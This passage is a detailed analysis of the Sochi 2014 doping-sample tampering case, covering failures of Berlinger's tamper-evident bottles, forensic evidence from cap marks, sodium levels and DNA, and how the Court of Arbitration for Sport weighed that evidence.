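But the trace Berlinger was now describing was much fainter than the one it had advertised. A customer who read about "visible traces" would have expected a laboratory receptionist to notice them, but the scratches were inside the cap and could be seen only with a microscope. The evidence also doesn't fully support the word "always". Champod's team would not rule out that someone could reopen a bottle without leaving any recognisable mark, and it had left fewer marks itself as it practised.

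More importantly, nobody was checking the bottles for signs of tampering. The people who received them at Sochi worked for the laboratory that was opening them at night, and the Lausanne laboratory then stored them without examining the caps under a microscope. Any traces left on the bottles therefore did nothing to protect the Sochi samples until Rodchenkov's confession gave somebody a reason to look.

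Routine inspection would have been hard to arrange. Champod told the court that examining one bottle took between 8 and 12 hours, with every face of the cap photographed under controlled light. At that rate, the 232 bottles his team examined for the IOC would have taken about 1,900 to 2,800 hours, and the lower figure is roughly a year's work for one person. Sport needs kits for more than 300,000 samples a year, so no laboratory system could examine every cap this way. Laboratories could have examined a small random selection, but somebody would first have had to work out what ordinary manufacture and closing do to the inside of a cap, as the Lausanne team had to do before it could interpret the marks it found.

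Tamper-evident seals also cannot help an archive recover evidence that has been removed. Rodchenkov's team poured the original urine away. Years later, scratches on a cap can show that the urine in the bottle is probably not the original sample, but they cannot show whether the original contained a drug.

### New bottles and a worse failure

Berlinger had meanwhile introduced a new bottle for the 2016 Summer Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. Berlinger (2016) called it "not comparable" with the one used at Sochi. Another version followed on 15 November that year. The company would not describe the improvements, and wrote that only a small circle within its development team knew about the changes or how often it made them. This secrecy may slow an attacker who cannot obtain the bottle, but it does little against one who can take a new bottle out of its packet, and it makes independent testing harder.

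In September 2017 the company released another model, the BEREG-KIT Geneva. On 19 January 2018, three weeks before the Winter Olympics in PyeongChang, the anti-doping laboratory in Cologne warned WADA that people might be able to open these bottles by hand after freezing them. Laboratories routinely freeze B samples, so the fault, if real, would affect bottles in ordinary storage.

Berlinger ran the Cologne laboratory's test and told WADA on 27 January 2018 that it could not reproduce the problem when it handled the bottles according to the instructions (WADA, 2018). The company had similarly said in 2016 that its kits were secure if customers used them properly. Such assurances cover accidents and careless staff but not deliberate tampering, because someone trying to break into a bottle will not follow the instructions.

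WADA then asked other laboratories and collection agencies, and several confirmed Cologne's finding. On 1 February it announced that some Geneva bottles would open by hand "without evidence of tampering", whether or not they had been frozen first, and even after the cap had locked properly. The last point matters because when WADA later explained why Berlinger stopped making the Geneva model, it referred to reports of "improper closing", which could suggest that users were at fault.

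Journalists from ARD, the broadcaster whose documentary had started the Russian inquiries in 2014, showed the problem on film. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative, they opened and resealed Geneva bottles, some of them several times, and also opened the 2016 model using more elaborate methods. The Initiative credits their film with prompting WADA to recommend the older bottle for PyeongChang, although WADA's account begins with the warning from Cologne. Both probably contributed to the decision.

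WADA found enough kits of the 2016 model to cover all the testing at the Games, and Berlinger agreed to resume making them. WADA said that users of this older model had reported no such fault. That was a fair reason to prefer it, but the journalists' work meant that WADA could not claim the bottle was secure, only that it was harder to open than the newer one. WADA told anti-doping organisations that had only Geneva bottles to keep using them until they could get others, since the alternative was to stop testing, and it gave laboratories an extra procedure for checking the kits.

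The Geneva failure was in one respect more serious than the one at Sochi. The FSB needed long preparation, a skilled team and a cooperative laboratory, and its work left scratches. A faulty Geneva bottle could be opened by hand, perhaps without leaving marks that any instrument could detect. This threatened honest athletes as much as the authorities, because someone who can open a bottle without trace can also put a drug into it.

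Some agencies asked athletes to do part of the checking. UK Anti-Doping's *UKAD issues advice to athletes regarding WADA investigation into Berlinger security bottles* told them to turn the cap as far as it would go, then try to unscrew it, try to lift it off and turn the bottle upside down. Each step takes seconds and would reveal a cap that had failed to lock. Tightening the cap fully also makes the bottle harder to force open later. The checks cannot detect a lock that fails after the athlete has left.

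On 2 March 2018 Berlinger informed WADA that a customer had seen bottles crack in the freezer. Most were Geneva bottles, but a few came from the latest batch of the older type that WADA had just recommended. Berlinger then withdrew from the doping control business with immediate effect, and WADA began looking for other suppliers.

In July 2018 Berlinger agreed with a Swedish anti-doping foundation, named after the former IOC medical official Arne Ljungqvist, to keep making the bottles and give the foundation the profits. Early in 2019 Berlinger announced that it would not withdraw from the market after all, because most national anti-doping agencies had asked it to stay. Given the earlier agreement, the Sports Integrity Initiative doubted whether the company had ever meant to leave. Meanwhile, faulty bottles were still in use. In December 2018, nearly 11 months after WADA's warning, the Norwegian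 pole vaulter Sondre Guttormsen opened three Geneva bottles after a doping test while his father filmed it.

Berlinger put the world market for these kits at $7 million to $9 million a year, or at most about $30 per sample. That is little revenue to support years of developing bottles that can resist a state security service. The small market also helps explain why agencies that had lost confidence in a bottle kept asking its maker for more.

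### The rules in 2025 and 2026

WADA does not issue a standard bottle. In statements in 2018, it stressed that manufacturers are responsible for developing and testing their products, and that each anti-doping organisation chooses its own equipment. That equipment has to meet article 6.3.4 of the International Standard for Testing and Investigations, WADA's rulebook for collecting samples. As WADA quoted it then, the article required at least a unique number on every bottle, a tamper-evident sealing system, no sign of the athlete's identity, and equipment that was clean and sealed before use.

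Those requirements have changed little since. When UK Anti-Doping (2023) invited bids for its supply contract, it listed the same four minimum conditions and added a requirement for a barcode or similar code that works with WADA's central database. The 2023 edition of the standard applied throughout 2025. An amended edition took effect in April 2026, but WADA's *Summary of Major Changes from the 2023 ISTI to the 2026 ISTI* lists only changes to blood collection, such as how long an athlete must rest beforehand. The *2027 International Standard for Testing* replaces that edition on 1 January 2027.

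Berlinger also has competition. The United States Anti-Doping Agency, in *SAFESystem by InnoVero Infographic*, promotes a plastic bottle whose cap has nine fins that lock against six teeth. According to the infographic, features built into the plastic will show the laboratory whether anyone has tried to open or copy the bottle. Berlinger made much the same promise about its Sochi bottles, and customers have no good reason to accept it from any company until outsiders with time, tools and spare bottles have tried to break in. Having more than one supplier at least gives agencies an alternative if a bottle proves faulty.

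WADA and UK Anti-Doping require the seal to be tamper-evident, but they don't specify how skilled an attacker it must expose or what instrument an inspector may need to see the trace. Under Berlinger's interpretation of "tamper-evident", the Sochi bottle would have met the requirement.

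## Cap marks, salt and DNA as signs of a reopened bottle

Replacing the urine could leave several traces. A tool could scratch the inside of the cap, added salt could raise the sodium in the urine above any level a kidney produces, and somebody else's urine would put the wrong DNA in the bottle. No single test can detect all of these traces, and McLaren and the IOC looked for each of them.

### The first examination of the caps

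McLaren drew up a list of 95 suspect samples from the "Duchess" spreadsheet, the names of certain medal winners and other information from Rodchenkov. The samples went from Lausanne to a laboratory in London. His toolmarks examiner looked at 11 B bottles picked at random from the list and found tool marks inside all 11 caps.

Choosing the bottles at random strengthens this result. If a quarter of the 95 caps had been unmarked, a random draw of 11 would have missed all of them less than one time in twenty. But every bottle on the list was already under suspicion, so the result can't be extended to Russian samples in general.

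By December 2016 the examiner had looked at 96 bottles from protected Olympic athletes and 21 from Paralympic athletes. McLaren wrote in his report that all of them had marks indicating tampering. A few pages later, however, he wrote that 18 of the Paralympic bottles had marks and that the examiner could not read the other three because sediment from leaked urine hid the caps. The second version is probably right, since it is more detailed and gives a reason for the three exceptions. In the summary, McLaren also refers to 44 examined samples in connection with medal winners, but he does not explain how that number relates to the 96.

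When an examiner finds marks on every bottle, it is hard to know whether someone opened them all or the examiner would have found marks in any cap. The best evidence that the examiner could tell opened bottles from unopened ones comes from Moscow. According to McLaren, the examiner also studied 26 bottles from a list of samples that Rodchenkov knew to be positive in December 2014, and found marks on 25. Rodchenkov had said that the laboratory never swapped the remaining one, and the examiner did not know this. An examiner guessing at random which bottle was unopened would have had a 1 in 26 chance of being right, so the result is encouraging, though it rests on a single bottle.

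### How the Lausanne team classified marks

The IOC reviewed the British examiner's report and decided that it needed a more thorough study that would hold up in court. The new mandate went to Champod's team at the University of Lausanne, and Schmid's commission dates it to 10 March 2017 in its report for the IOC (2017). The team obtained bottles from the same production lot as those used at Sochi.

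The team first had to learn what an innocent cap looks like. As the Court of Arbitration for Sport describes the experiments, the examiners unpacked 22 new bottles and recorded every mark already inside the caps. They closed the bottles and recorded the marks again. Then they forced 11 of them open, closed them once more and looked for what had changed, and later they did the same with another ten. This gave them three classes of mark:

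- F marks come from manufacture.
- U marks come from normal use, when the spring, the metal ring or the glass rubs against the plastic as the cap goes on.
- T marks come from forced opening. The tool can make them directly, and so can the metal ring as the tool pushes it up.

A mark labelled T on a Sochi bottle is similar in size, position, shape and direction to the marks that tools left in the experiments, but Champod cautioned that this does not establish what made it.

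The examiners classified the marks on each Sochi bottle's cap from photographs. A second team then classified the same photographs without knowing the first team's conclusion, and the two teams met to settle any disagreements. The suspect bottles were mixed with 12 bottles whose history the team knew and 24 other bottles from the Games, which served as blind controls. The examiners classified all 12 known bottles correctly.

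Champod reported on the first 127 suspect bottles in November 2017. By mid-January 2018 his team had finished all 232.

| Finding | First 127 bottles | All 232 bottles | 24 blind controls | Weight Champod gave the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple T marks | 25 | 36 | 0 | Over 1,000 times more probable if someone forced the bottle open |
| Isolated T marks | 18 | 18 | 2 | Neutral |
| No T marks | 84 | 178 | 22 | Over 10 times more probable if nobody did |

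All 36 bottles with multiple T marks held samples from protected athletes.

The weights in the last column compare how well two explanations account for a finding, and they have to be combined with other evidence about the bottle to give a probability of tampering. If an investigator starts with even odds that someone opened a bottle, and the cap has no T marks, a factor of ten lowers the chance of tampering to about 9 per cent. If other strong evidence had already put the odds at nine to one in favour of tampering, the same finding would leave them close to even. A clean cap is therefore much less reassuring for an athlete on the Duchess list than for one whom nobody suspects.

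The figure of 1,000 depends heavily on judgement. Champod's team never saw multiple T marks on a normally closed bottle, but it had studied only 22 of those, plus the 24 controls. With no occurrences in 46 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6.5 per cent. Based on the counts alone, multiple T marks are at least 15 times more probable on a forced bottle than on a normally closed one. The rest of the factor comes from the examiners' view, which is reasonable but not based on a measured frequency, that marks of this shape in several places are very unlike anything that closing a cap produces.

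The count of isolated T marks was 18 after 127 bottles and still 18 after 232, so either the last 105 bottles had none or the team reclassified some of the earlier ones. This is odd, because the controls had such marks at a rate of two in 24, which would predict about nine in 105. The examiners may have become stricter about what they counted as a T mark. This matters little for the conclusions, since Champod treated isolated marks as neutral, but it suggests that the boundary between the classes was not completely stable.

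### How far the bottles had been closed

Champod also tried to work out how tightly each suspect bottle had been closed before anyone forced it open. A cap sits further down the glass when it is closed more tightly. Some T marks run at an angle, and their height inside the cap indicates where the shoulder of the glass was when the tool went in.

Of the 25 bottles with multiple T marks, 15 had oblique marks that the team could measure, and he estimated that all 15 had first been closed to 12 clicks or fewer. The Court of Arbitration for Sport records that most of the estimates were below ten. Yet when the 127 bottles reached the examiners, 121 were closed to 14 clicks or more, as were 22 of the 24 controls. If the estimates are right, somebody closed the 15 bottles loosely at first, and they were tightened later. Schmid's commission at the IOC thought the people who first closed the bottles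 might have left them loose on purpose.

The estimates are much weaker evidence than the marks. Alexey Bushin and Evgeniya Burova, of the Russian Federal Centre of Forensic Science, gave evidence for the athletes. They complained that Champod's reports never defined "oblique". They also pointed out that when his team tried the method on 21 bottles whose closure it knew, only five results were roughly correct. How much this weakens the estimates depends on the size of the errors, because a method that is usually wrong by one or two clicks could still tell nine clicks from 14. Without knowing how large the errors were, it is unwise to infer an athlete's intent.

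### Other explanations for the marks

The athletes' experts argued that Champod had compared only two possibilities, forced opening and normal use. Geoffrey Arnold, a forensic scientist, told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that he had made similar-looking marks by using a finger to move the ring and spring inside a cap. He added that grit trapped under the ring could scratch the plastic as the cap went on. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted a Russian expert who also said that the scratches could come from manipulation other than a swap.

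Bushin and Burova objected that Champod's team had experimented on empty bottles, whereas the Sochi bottles were full. They also criticised a rule that counted any mark the examiners could not identify as a T mark. The Swedish National Forensic Centre had noted this rule in its audit but said such marks might lead to a neutral conclusion. The rule therefore probably inflated the number of isolated T marks more than the number of bottles with several T marks.

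The blind controls are the best evidence against most of these objections. All 24 came from the same Games, and none had multiple T marks. If grit, transport or ordinary handling produced multiple T marks on a fifth of all bottles, the rate among the first 127, the chance of finding none in 24 controls would be about one in 200.

On one bottle, the British examiner recorded seven sets of marks, while Champod's team later recorded more than 40 T marks. Arnold also inferred that most of the marks had appeared between the two examinations, though the figures are not directly comparable because a set may contain many single marks. The controls cannot rule this out, because the bottles on McLaren's list had been to London and back and the controls may not have been. Handling there could have damaged the caps of protected athletes in particular, but the salt results, described below, make this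 unlikely.

### Why the two examinations gave different results

McLaren's examiner found marks on all 96 Olympic bottles, whereas Champod's team found multiple T marks on 36 of 232 (16 per cent). Much of the gap comes from the choice of bottles. McLaren tested samples from protected athletes, while the IOC set out to test every Russian sample from the Games, including those of athletes nobody had accused.

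Selection cannot explain all of it, though. Champod's team found T marks of any kind on only 54 bottles. If McLaren's 96 bottles were among the 232, which seems likely, the team in Lausanne found no T marks on at least 42 bottles that the British examiner considered marked.

McLaren's and Champod's examinations must have used different thresholds. McLaren reported whether a cap had marks indicative of tampering. Champod's team discounted marks that manufacture or normal closing could have caused, then required several T marks before treating a bottle as probably forced. As a count of opened bottles, McLaren's figure is probably too high and Champod's too low. The stricter threshold is better for a disciplinary case against an individual.

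### The salt measurements

The second test measured sodium, a component of table salt. McLaren had 40 A samples tested for his July 2016 report. His team chose 32 of them for their specific gravity or for marks on their caps, and two athletes' representatives, Beckie Scott of WADA and Claudia Bokel of the IOC, picked the other eight at random. Six samples contained more salt than a healthy body can produce.

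By December the London laboratory had tested 56 more samples. These apparently added no high readings, since the total was still six, but McLaren now also reported two impossibly low readings, which he took as a sign that someone had added water. He noted that all eight matching B bottles had marks on their caps. The marks don't strengthen the case against these eight samples, because his examiner had found marks on every Olympic bottle.

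The units in that report are wrong. It gives one ice hockey player's two readings as 13.2 and 11.2 "ng/ml", or billionths of a gram per millilitre, which would mean her urine had almost no salt in it. If the unit should be milligrams of sodium per millilitre, the readings convert to about 574 and 487 millimoles per litre (mmol/l), the unit the later experts used. The IOC's expert reported 585 and 494 mmol/l for a hockey player with two high samples, who is almost certainly the same woman. The close agreement between the two sets of measurements makes a gross laboratory error unlikely.

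With the units corrected, the two low sodium readings should also carry little weight as evidence. McLaren's expert set the lower limit of normal at 0.57, or about 25 mmol/l. Athletes at the 2010 Vancouver Games, whom no one suspected of a swap, had readings as low as 11 and 12. Kidneys hold back sodium when the body is short of water, and the IOC's own expert told the arbitrators that he could draw no conclusion from low values.

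### The comparison with Vancouver

McLaren had relied on a kidney specialist's opinion of what is physiologically possible. The IOC wanted a reference group as well. Burnier (2017), in *Expert Medical Report*, used 250 samples from the Vancouver Games to establish what athletes' urine normally contains, then looked for Russian samples from Sochi that were far outside that range. He compared 250 Sochi samples according to the arbitrators' award, but 130 according to Schmid's commission at the IOC.

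Burnier counted a sample as an outlier if its sodium was more than three standard deviations above the Vancouver mean. For men the mean was 95 mmol/l and the standard deviation 49, which gives a limit of 243. The limit for women was 190. Thirteen Sochi samples exceeded these limits, five from men and eight from women.

An outlier in this sense is unusual but not impossible, since the highest sodium reading among the Vancouver men was 250, just over the limit. The case for tampering depends on how far the 13 samples exceeded the limit and what else they contained. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the highest Sochi readings were 843 for men and 719 for women. Chloride, the other component of table salt, was also very high in those samples, but potassium and calcium, which often rise with sodium when someone eats a great deal, were not.

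Burnier also checked creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Creatinine normally rises with sodium as urine becomes more concentrated, but in the 13 outliers the sodium was far too high for the creatinine. All 13 samples came from bobsledders, women hockey players, women skiers and a woman biathlete. Repeat tests of the same people make it hard to believe that this clustering merely reflects a salty diet shared by team-mates. One bobsledder's sodium went from 62 to 845 mmol/l in five days, and a skier's from 37 to 484 in 11. Burnier thought manipulation was less likely for another bobsledder, because the high reading was close to the normal range.

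### How much salt a swap needs

A rough calculation shows which swaps this test could detect. Raising specific gravity by 0.010 takes roughly 14 grams of table salt per litre. At 58.4 grams per mole, that adds about 240 mmol of sodium to each litre.

If the stored urine started at the Vancouver men's average of 95 mmol/l, it would end up at about 335, well above Burnier's limit of 243. A correction half the size would bring it only to 215, and the sample would look normal.

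The athletes' expert, David Charytan of Harvard Medical School, set a much higher limit. He told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that there is no normal range for sodium in urine, because it depends on what a person has recently eaten and drunk. He cited a study of 887 people in Japan with readings up to 307. He considered readings between 300 and 450 mmol/l unusual but possible, those between 450 and 600 unlikely to be natural, and those above 600 outside what a body can produce. The limit of 600 is more persuasive than one set by the IOC's witness because the athletes' own witness conceded it.

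Someone would have to add about 30 grams of salt per litre to raise a sample's sodium from 95 mmol/L to Charytan's limit of 600, which would increase the specific gravity by 0.021. Urine's specific gravity normally ranges from 1.000 to 1.035, so only a very large correction would cross the limit. Several of the readings that Burnier considered suspicious, including 484, 485, 494, 585 and 596, were below it.

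Aleksandr Zubkov won two gold medals in bobsleigh at Sochi. His sample of 23 February 2014 contained 847 mmol/l, or about 49 grams of salt per litre, which is nearly one and a half times as salty as seawater. His sample from 5 February had a normal salt level. Burnier and Charytan agreed that no natural process could explain the later result. Zubkov said that he had eaten the same food as everyone else in the Olympic Village and offered no explanation.

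Charytan also questioned the measurements. The laboratory's instrument could not read above 350 mmol/l, so technicians diluted the saltiest samples and multiplied the result, which would also multiply any error. Burnier replied that he had reviewed the laboratory's quality controls and found the dilution reliable. The London readings for the hockey player support Burnier's view.

The bobsledder with 845 mmol/l had a recorded specific gravity of 1.028, but that much salt in plain water would already give about 1.035. Charytan had warned that such a mismatch could mean an error in either measurement. The type of instrument may explain it. Doping control officers often use a refractometer, which estimates density from how much the urine bends light and underestimates the effect of salt. A five per cent salt solution reads about 1.022 on a refractometer, although its true specific gravity is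 about 1.036. On that scale, the bobsledder's salt would account for about 0.021 of the reading, which fits the recorded figure well.

If the Sochi staff matched their samples with a refractometer, they needed about 23 grams of salt per litre to raise the specific gravity by 0.010, which adds about 390 mmol of sodium per litre. The 240 mmol calculated above would then be a minimum, and the salt test would have caught smaller corrections than that calculation suggests.

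Charytan said that anyone planning such a scheme could easily have found a better additive than salt, such as urea, which urine already contains in large amounts. He was probably right about the chemistry, but the Moscow laboratory did use salt. McLaren published a May 2015 email about a boxer's sample that advised diluting stored urine and then "adding salt" to raise the density.

### Comparing the salt with the caps

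Schmid's commission at the IOC compared the two tests on the same 127 bottles:

| | Multiple T marks | Isolated T marks | No T marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High salt (13 samples) | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal salt (114 samples) | 15 | 16 | 83 |

Multiple T marks appeared on 77 per cent of the bottles with salty urine and on 13 per cent of the others. This is the strongest argument against innocent explanations for the marks and the salt. Grit under a cap might explain the marks and a salty dinner might explain the salt, but neither would explain why the two tend to occur together. Rough handling in London might have damaged the bottles that travelled there, but it would not have damaged the salty ones more often than the others.

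The table also gives some idea of how often each test misses a swap. If someone tampered with all 13 salty samples, the cap examination clearly identified ten, gave a neutral result for two and missed one. Schmid's commission took the missed bottle as proof that a cap could come off without leaving marks. A clean cap appeared on 8 per cent of the salty samples and 92 per cent of the blind controls. That ratio of about 12 fits Champod's estimate of more than ten surprisingly well, though with such small numbers the match may be partly luck.

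The salt test missed more, since 15 of the 25 bottles with multiple T marks held urine with normal salt. When the Paralympic samples also showed nothing unusual, McLaren explained that the stored urine must already have been close to the right density. That may well be true, but a normal salt reading is still no evidence of a swap. For the bottles with normal salt, the case depends on the cap marks and Rodchenkov's account.

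### Whose DNA was in the bottles

The DNA test was unlikely to reveal a swap for most protected athletes, because the replacement urine was their own. McLaren tested 16 samples from athletes on the Duchess list. He also searched anti-doping laboratories in Stockholm, Cologne and Lausanne for other urine from the same people for comparison, and all the DNA matched.

He then turned to 12 of the late additions, who might have had little or no clean urine in storage. This was a better test of Rodchenkov's story, because it singled out in advance the athletes whose samples were most likely to contain the wrong DNA. The two women hockey players whose samples contained male DNA were both in this group.

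The IOC asked Vincent Castella, who runs a forensic genetics laboratory in Lausanne, to check two women's samples. He looked for the Y chromosome, which women do not normally have. The Court of Arbitration for Sport reports that he found DNA from at least three men in one sample and apparently from a single man in the other.

Castella also estimated how much male urine the bottles might contain. One sample had 20 times as much female DNA as male. Female urine holds about six times as much DNA as the same volume of male urine, because it usually carries more cells. If a bottle contains *f* parts of female urine and *m* parts of male urine, the ratio of female to male DNA is 6*f*/*m*. Setting this equal to 20 gives *f*/*m* = 3.3, or about 77 per cent female urine and 23 per cent male. Castella told the court the ratio was roughly 70 to 30. In the other sample the DNA ratio was 40 to 1, which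 gives 87 to 13, close to his figure of 85 to 15.

These percentages depend on the assumption that female urine has six times as much DNA as male urine. The first sample would be 87 per cent female if the factor were three, and 67 per cent if it were ten. Susan Pope, the athletes' DNA expert, said there was very little research on the factor and that the number of cells people shed varies a great deal.

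Her more basic objection was that the test cannot tell what fluid the DNA came from. If the male DNA did not come from urine, the calculation has no meaning. She gave several other ways in which it could have reached the bottle:

- Sexual contact before the test could have left male DNA on the athlete's body. Castella agreed that this was possible.
- Someone at the doping control station could have touched the collection cup or talked over it, spraying tiny drops of saliva.
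- The cup or bottle could have carried DNA from the factory. Manufacturers make such equipment sterile, which does not remove DNA. German police once hunted a serial offender, the "Phantom of Heilbronn", whose DNA turned out to belong to someone involved in making the swabs.
- The laboratory that tested the urine could have contaminated it.

Pope said the amounts of male DNA were within the range she had seen in contaminated forensic samples. She wanted investigators to rule out contamination more formally before drawing strong conclusions, for example by comparing the male DNA with that of the doping control officers. Castella thought contamination unlikely because he could detect the male DNA in only four millilitres of urine, and because a factory worker would probably have left one man's DNA, not four men's across the two samples.

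Pope's criticism is fair for the player whose salt level was normal. The only evidence in her case was the male DNA and the marks on the cap, and each could have an innocent explanation. The criticism is less convincing for the other player, because McLaren found male DNA and abnormal salt in both of her samples from the Games. Contamination would have had to happen twice, and it would not explain the salt.

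Samples from later in 2014 show that DNA testing can detect a swap when the people swapping urine have run out of the athlete's own. A male skater's three samples from Sochi all had the same DNA, but a sample attributed to him that October contained somebody else's urine. McLaren found DNA discrepancies in eight of the samples that WADA had removed from Moscow. Saliva or a stray cell can add a second person's DNA to a bottle, but it cannot easily replace the athlete's.

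### What each test can detect

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses | Innocent causes to rule out | What a normal result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks inside the cap | Forced opening with a tool | An opening that leaves few or no marks; what was in the bottle before | Grit, handling of the ring and spring, damage after the Games | Moderate evidence that nobody forced the bottle |
| High sodium | A large upward correction of the density | Swaps that needed little or no salt, and dilution with water | An extreme diet below about 450 mmol/l; laboratory error | Very little, since most bottles with multiple T marks had normal salt |
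| Low sodium | Possibly dilution with water | Most dilution | Dehydration | Almost nothing |
| DNA | Urine from another person | A swap that used the athlete's own urine | Sexual contact, contaminated equipment, saliva, laboratory contamination | That the urine is probably the athlete's, but not when the athlete gave it |

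## How arbitrators weighed the evidence of tampering

The forensic tests could show that somebody had probably opened a bottle. The IOC wanted to take medals from athletes, but it did not accuse any of them of opening the bottles. A sanction was justified only if somebody had opened the bottle, somebody had replaced the urine, and the athlete had taken part. Each of these needed its own proof, because marks inside a cap do not show what the bottle held, and in principle the FSB could have swapped the urine of an athlete who knew nothing about it.

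### From the scheme to the athlete

Denis Oswald's commission at the IOC said it would judge each athlete individually but, once it had established that a general scheme existed, would take that scheme into account in every case. The Swiss Federal Tribunal's *International Olympic Committee v. X.________, 4A_382/2018* (2019) recounts the commission's reasoning. The commission compared its work to assembling a puzzle and was satisfied that the laboratory had swapped samples. It then found it inconceivable that the Russian athletes were not involved, reasoning that the scheme, like a fine Swiss watch, could not run with a cog missing.

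This argument has some force, since the laboratory needed the athletes' own clean urine and the athletes were the obvious source. But it supports a conclusion only about athletes in general. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2017/A/5434 Olga Vilukhina v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)*, a 2020 award in a biathlete's appeal, the commission weighed two possibilities: the athletes knew of the scheme and took part, or it ran without their knowledge. Another possibility is that some athletes knew everything, while others handed over urine for what they took to be one more unofficial test. If 95 per cent of the 43 sanctioned athletes had taken part knowingly, about two would still be innocent, and the watch argument would not show which two.

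CAS heard 39 of the appeals together. Two panels of three arbitrators listened to the common evidence in Geneva from 22 to 27 January 2018 and then decided each case separately. They upheld 28 appeals in full and 11 in part. In the partly upheld cases they confirmed a violation but replaced the lifetime Olympic ban with exclusion from the 2018 Winter Games, as LawInSport's *CAS delivers two reasoned awards in the matter of 39 Russian athletes* reports. (That text counts 12 such cases, but 28 from 39 leaves 11.)

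The IOC had to prove its case to the panels' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard above a balance of probabilities and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under this standard, CAS requires stronger proof for more serious accusations. The panels accepted that the IOC cannot compel witnesses to testify or demand documents, and that it could ask arbitrators to fill gaps in the evidence by inference. But the IOC was accusing each athlete of joining a conspiracy, and the panels wanted proof that the athlete had knowingly committed a specific act that broke a specific rule.

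The panel upheld the appeal of Alexander Legkov, a cross-country skier who won two medals at Sochi, without ruling on whether the scheme existed, though it recognised "significant evidence" that it did. It held that even if the scheme were established, Legkov would not necessarily be guilty. The IOC had not shown excess salt or another person's DNA in his samples.

Oswald's commission and CAS both applied the standard of comfortable satisfaction. Their main disagreement was about what the IOC had to prove. The commission was willing to infer an athlete's involvement from the scheme, while CAS wanted evidence of what the athlete had personally done. In a statement after the February decisions, the IOC complained that CAS had required a higher threshold of evidence than the commission, which does not quite describe the difference.

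CAS was right about participation, but it was arguably too cautious about whether anyone had opened a given bottle. The scheme is directly relevant to that question. If the laboratory was opening protected athletes' bottles night after night, marks in a protected athlete's cap are more likely to come from a tool than the same marks in a cap picked at random. The panel had said it would consider the scheme only as far as an individual case required, and deciding whether a bottle had been opened did require considering it.

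The IOC appealed Legkov's case to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court. Sportlegis' *No Surprises* (2019) calls this the IOC's first appeal against a CAS award. The IOC argued only that the CAS panel had violated its right to be heard, by ignoring its main argument and by deciding the case on grounds nobody could have foreseen. On 15 January 2019 the tribunal dismissed the appeal and ordered the IOC to pay 5,000 Swiss francs in costs. It considered that the IOC was really asking it to reassess the evidence.

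The judges held that whether an individual's guilt can follow from the existence of a large scheme is a point of law, which they cannot review in international arbitration. The CAS approach therefore stands, but the court did not rule on whether it was correct. The IOC said afterwards that it had appealed to protect clean athletes, according to Infobae's *IOC Disappointed at Decision of Swiss Federal Tribunal* (2021).

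### Five objections to the cap marks

In the cases of Legkov and the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov, the arbitrators ruled that the marks inside the caps were not sufficient proof that anyone had opened the bottles. They gave the same five reasons in both cases, several of which came from the athletes' experts. Champod replied in a further report in July 2018 and again in February 2020, when three biathletes' appeals were still pending.

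Champod had compared forced opening only with normal use, as the IOC had asked him to. Geoffrey Arnold, the athletes' forensic expert, had said that transport might cause such marks, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport could not exclude this because nobody had tested it. That was a fair criticism of the report, but the arbitrators did not mention the 24 blind controls in their reasons on the marks. Those bottles had also travelled from Sochi to Lausanne, and none had multiple T marks.

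Champod later added that a comparison of the bottles examined first by McLaren's examiner and then by his own team showed no increase in marks. This answers Arnold's suggestion that marks had accumulated between the two examinations, which the controls could not settle.

By 2020 Arnold had offered further explanations. Ice might push the metal parts against the plastic as the urine froze, or an athlete full of adrenaline after a good result might fiddle with the cap. Champod replied that the metal parts cannot move once the cap is closed. That is less convincing for bottles that were closed loosely, as Champod himself had estimated some of the Sochi bottles were. The controls are a better answer, since laboratories routinely freeze B samples.

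Arnold told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that it would be important to know whether marked bottles coincided with good results. They did not for Olga Vilukhina, the biathlete whose appeal the panel was hearing. Her bottle from 9 February 2014, when she won silver in the sprint, had no T marks. Her marked bottle was from 16 February, when she did not race.

The arbitrators' second reason concerned how tightly Champod's team had closed its test bottles. Berlinger's instructions told users to turn the cap until it would go no further, but the team had experimented on bottles with looser caps, which pick up fewer scratches when forced. The Court of Arbitration for Sport reasoned that if the athletes had closed their bottles fully, as they all said they had, Champod's method should have left more and clearer marks than his team found on the Sochi caps.

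The IOC answered that the bottles had been loosely closed. But the evidence for this was the height of the same marks, which indicated looseness only if a tool had made them. In 2018 it was therefore sound to object that this evidence could not independently confirm that a tool had been used.

Champod then opened bottles closed to 15 clicks or more, using two tools on roughly opposite sides of the cap. The bottles stood upright and contained liquid, and the tools left the same kinds of marks as before. This result superseded the Swedish audit's finding that his earlier method could not open fully closed bottles without serious damage. It also weakened the Russian Investigative Committee's position on both tightly and loosely closed bottles.

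The new experiment also answered the objection by the Russian experts Bushin and Burova that Champod had used empty bottles. He had always maintained that liquid made no difference, but his team had not tested this before.

However, the improvement weakened the IOC's argument that loose caps showed athletes' involvement, because the FSB did not need athletes to leave their caps loose if it could open a fully closed bottle. The Court of Arbitration for Sport held in 2020 that a loose cap might still help to show personal involvement but was not decisive.

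The arbitrators also criticised the lack of a category for inconclusive marks, because attributing every scratch to manufacture, normal use or a tool implied more certainty than the evidence allowed. Champod replied that his examiners assigned any disputed mark to normal use, which favours the athlete. But the Swedish auditors had said that marks nobody could identify counted as T marks. The two accounts may describe different situations, such as a mark the examiners disagreed about and one that neither could explain. Even so, Champod never fully answered the arbitrators' objection.

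Champod later found evidence of tampering that did not depend on classifying scratches. Another authority had asked him to examine a Sochi bottle, and residue inside its cap showed that a large tooth of the metal ring had once pressed where a small tooth now sat. He concluded that someone had opened the bottle, removed the ring and put it, or a substitute, back in a different position. Grit or careless handling by a courier would be very unlikely to cause this change.

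### What 11 untouched bottles can prove

The remaining objection concerned Champod's benchmark for normal wear, which, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, he had based on only 11 bottles. The arbitrators called this sample relatively small but did not work out what its size meant for his findings.

Let *p* be the chance that an untouched bottle shows several marks that look like tool marks. The chance that 11 untouched bottles all lack them is (1 − *p*)¹¹. The highest value of *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes the probability 0.05:

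*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

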